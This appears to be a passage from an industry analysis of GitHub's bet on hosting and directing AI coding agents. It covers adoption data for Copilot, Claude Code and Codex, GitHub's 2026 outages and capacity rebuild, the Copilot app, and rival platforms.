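The best public evidence for GitHub's bet is the data on Copilot's agent, since developers often start that agent on GitHub itself. It had more commits than any other agent in the 2025 census, spread across 85,739 projects. In the Java sample it accounted for 31% of the agents' pull requests, compared with about 15% in the 2025 sample from more popular repositories. Claude Code's share rose much more, from about 1% to 29%. Some of the apparent change may come from differences between the projects sampled. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that the Java projects were mostly small and young, with a median of three stars (bookmarks users give to projects they like), while every project in the earlier sample had more than 100.

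Claude Code was also growing in the months around the launch. Khosravani and Mockus found 886,122 of its commits between December 2025 and April 2026, or about 177,000 a month, up from 106,000 a month over the previous eight months. Claude Code made half of the commits in the later count, which excluded Copilot's agent.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars, as of October 2026. Zarzycki checked the latest 100 commits of projects that keep written instructions for agents. Among the projects with at least one commit carrying an AI marker, 88% had a marker from Claude. This is partly because only some tools add a marker by default. Projects also set their own rules, and more forbid crediting an AI in commit messages than require it.

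None of this shows where a developer started the agent. A pull request with Claude's name on it might come from a terminal, Anthropic's cloud or the Copilot menu.

Use of coding agents on GitHub is broad but uneven. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had used them, and its companion paper, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found more than twice that level in newer projects. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), which covered 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 repositories, found that heavy use was concentrated in a small minority of projects. Projects with one to five contributors had a larger share of their people involved in agent work than big projects did. That is slightly awkward for GitHub, because its case for central control is strongest in large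 organisations, though large open-source projects may be a poor guide to companies.

### Claude and Codex through Copilot

The number of Claude and Codex sessions that people start through Copilot would be the most direct test of the bet. GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have published that figure, or even the number of users.

GitHub must have the usage data, because it bills for these sessions and each agent has its own GitHub App. Its silence is weak evidence that use is low, since companies like to publish impressive numbers. But high numbers would be awkward too, because they would show how many Copilot customers prefer a competitor's agent to GitHub's. GitHub may also have promised its partners to keep the figures private.

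Outside researchers could fill part of the gap by counting the pull requests that the two apps open in public repositories, but this would miss the private repositories where most companies work.

Spending figures don't show whether agent work will stay on GitHub either. Rojas puts businesses' spending on AI coding this year above $34 billion and says two companies took the large majority of it, but doesn't name them. If Microsoft isn't one of the two, most of the money is going to the makers of agents that use GitHub only to deliver their work, much as Dylan Patel predicted in 2025.

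### The strain on GitHub

Hosting agents' output has required GitHub to plan for much more capacity. GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold in October 2025, the month it announced Agent HQ. By February 2026, when Claude and Codex arrived, it had decided it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. GitHub (2026) attributed this mainly to agents, whose use had accelerated sharply since the second half of December. A single pull request can involve code storage, permission checks, automated tests, search and notifications, so more pull requests increase the load on all of these systems at once.

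On 23 April, a software fault in GitHub's merge queue, which combines approved changes in order, caused some merges to undo changes that teams had already accepted. It affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. Git still held every commit, but GitHub couldn't safely repair every project automatically. The fault affected few customers and wasn't caused by a shortage of capacity. It was still embarrassing for GitHub, because a reliable record of what a team has approved is the main thing it offers that an agent's maker doesn't.

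In June, GitHub (2026) reported that commits had nearly doubled in a year to more than 1.4 billion a month. Monthly commits had reached 2.9 billion by August. On 17 August, an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes disrupted GitHub's website, sign-in, pull requests, issues, GitHub Actions and Copilot.

GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) explains that traffic reached a new peak and a critical component in one data centre failed to scale with it. Vladimir Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, called this a capacity failure and wrote that the growth in commits "does not excuse these outages". Copilot took longer to recover than most services because errors set off a loop of repeated requests that added to the traffic. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* noted that GitHub's immediate fixes wouldn't change the trend of developers handing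 more and more code to AI.

According to GitHub (2026), a failure on 6 August disrupted Actions for almost 11 hours. On 20 August, at least 54 organisations saw late or missing status updates for tasks they had given to Copilot's cloud agent. The agent finished those tasks, but for a while the organisations could not reliably see that.

Such failures hurt agents that GitHub runs more than agents that run elsewhere and only push their work to GitHub. Claude Code on a laptop can keep editing and committing during an outage, since Git stores the history locally, and push the commits later. An agent that needs a GitHub Actions machine may not start. Unreliable service therefore gives developers a reason to run their agents elsewhere, even if they never consider moving their code.

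GitHub responded by adding more than 3 million processor cores and 120 petabytes of fast storage. By the autumn it had added 4 million cores and 160 petabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*. GitHub is also moving from its own data centres to Azure, which carried 12% of its platform load in May and 58% in August. GitHub (2026) said in its availability report for June that it had paused the increase in Azure's share for about a month after an incident on 21 May and had missed a target. Actions, the service at the centre of the 6 August failure, was still running entirely in GitHub's own data centres, which GitHub (2026) said contributed to the capacity shortage.

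GitHub's engineers later reported 7.38 billion commits for September, more than double the August level, but this figure and the earlier ones probably measure different things. If commits never exceeded 1.4 billion a month up to April or 2.9 billion from May to August, then adding September's 7.38 billion gives at most about 29 billion for the year, well short of the 34.3 billion in Octoverse. GitHub doesn't appear to have explained the difference. Both sets of figures show very fast growth, but they shouldn't be compared directly.

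### Rebuilding GitHub for agents

On 6 October, Celenza set out GitHub's longer-term answer in *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* (2026). GitHub's storage system, Spokes, normally keeps five full copies of each repository on different servers, and all five take part in every push. This protects the code, but it makes each push only as fast as the slowest server.

If each server is slow on a share *p* of pushes, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* servers delays a push is

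1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, five copies delay about 5% of pushes and ten copies delay nearly 10%. GitHub could add copies to serve more reads, but each one slows writes. Agents increase both reads and writes, because they push constantly and each push can lead to thousands of reads as automated jobs fetch the code to test and scan it.

In the new design, the servers have to agree only when a branch moves to a new version. Storing the files, checking them and scanning them for passwords can happen separately, with the data in Azure's storage service. Smith reports that GitHub's internal benchmarks showed up to 35 times as much write capacity, but that is a best case, and customers will probably see less.

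In October, *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* (White and Dye, 2026) reported that GitHub had copied all but about one in ten million repositories to Azure. In November, *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) described storage that would let thousands of agents push to a single repository at once.

The rebuild should help GitHub remain the host, but it does little for the second half of the bet. Faster pushes help developers who run Claude Code in a terminal as much as those who choose Claude in the Copilot menu. GitHub also earns less from terminal users, who may pay for storage and test time but don't buy AI credits.

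### The Copilot app

The Copilot app is GitHub's most direct attempt to become the place where people direct agents. GitHub released it in June 2026 as a technical preview for paying Copilot customers. Its "My Work" screen shows agent sessions, issues, pull requests and background jobs across a developer's connected repositories. One agent might investigate a fault in a live product while another answers review comments. Each session has its own working copy of the code, so the agents don't overwrite each other's changes. The app also has "canvases", shared screens where a developer and an agent can both edit a plan or follow a release.

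GitHub argued that such a system belonged on GitHub because that was "already where the code, the reviews, the issues, and the teams are". This is its clearest public statement of why it expects agent work to stay there. In the announcement, the technology head of Avanade, a consultancy that Microsoft co-founded, called the app a "much-needed control center". GitHub doesn't appear to have published how many people use it.

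The argument that agent work will stay on GitHub is most convincing for code review. Octoverse found that 87% of agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests, so reviewers often have more to check. Mitch Ashley of Futurum Group calls the backlog of unchecked work that agents can create "verification debt". GitHub sells Copilot code review to help with this, and it already has the rules and approvals that reviewers need.

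But some teams may be reviewing very little. In the Java projects that Milanese and colleagues studied, agent-supported pull requests took a median of 36 minutes to merge, compared with 9.7 hours for human ones. In the median project, only three people opened pull requests, and many of them may have been merging their own agents' work. Developers who do that get less from GitHub's review tools and have less reason to direct their agents from GitHub.

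Microsoft's other products suggest it doesn't expect all agent work to happen on GitHub either. The June announcement also included Copilot code review for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's other service for hosting code, and a toolkit for building Copilot's agent system into a customer's own programs. In October, Constantin reported, Satya Nadella said this system was now available in Foundry as well. These are sensible ways to sell more AI, but they let customers run Microsoft's agents without starting them on GitHub.

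At the October conference, Parikh presented GitHub as an "end-to-end software delivery system". That month, GitHub also extended the app to tasks that may not involve a repository. Copilot can now use material from Slack and Figma, generate images and, in a preview, operate other programs to complete an expense report. Storing a company's code gives GitHub no particular advantage with expense reports, and OpenAI is trying to sell Codex for similar office work.

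### Challengers to GitHub

GitHub's outages gave competitors an opportunity. The best-known independent challenger is Entire, the start-up of Thomas Dohmke, who used to run GitHub and knows its weaknesses well. Entire doesn't appear to have released usage figures, and it is too early to judge whether teams will move their code there.

Pierre looked like another challenger. In April, The Pixel Pioneers' *Does GitHub still merit “top git platform for AI-native development” status?* (2026) described its Code Storage as the kind of "git for AI agents" that GitHub had failed to build. The product seemed to be in a closed test at the time, with few details about customers. The Pixel Pioneers expected more teams to try small competitors or run Git on their own servers if the outages continued. OpenAI has since agreed to buy Pierre, so it is unlikely to stay independent.

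Every published measure of activity on GitHub is rising, and there is no sign of a general departure. But these totals would not show the loss of a few demanding customers. OpenAI has moved its own code off GitHub, and Anthropic has reportedly moved its main repository too. Both use agents far more heavily than most companies, so they may be unusual, or they may have reached GitHub's limits before everyone else. If others are going to reach the same limits, the rebuild matters a great deal.

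A team that leaves GitHub can at least take its agents' instructions with it easily, because they are files in the repository and are copied with the code. Zarzycki found that 26.3% of popular, active repositories had a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions for building the project, testing it and proposing changes. The share was 59.6% among the 89 most popular projects. AGENTS.md is an open format, and Claude Code began to support it in September 2026. Where a project has both files, one usually just points to the other, so a team can write its rules once for several companies' agents.
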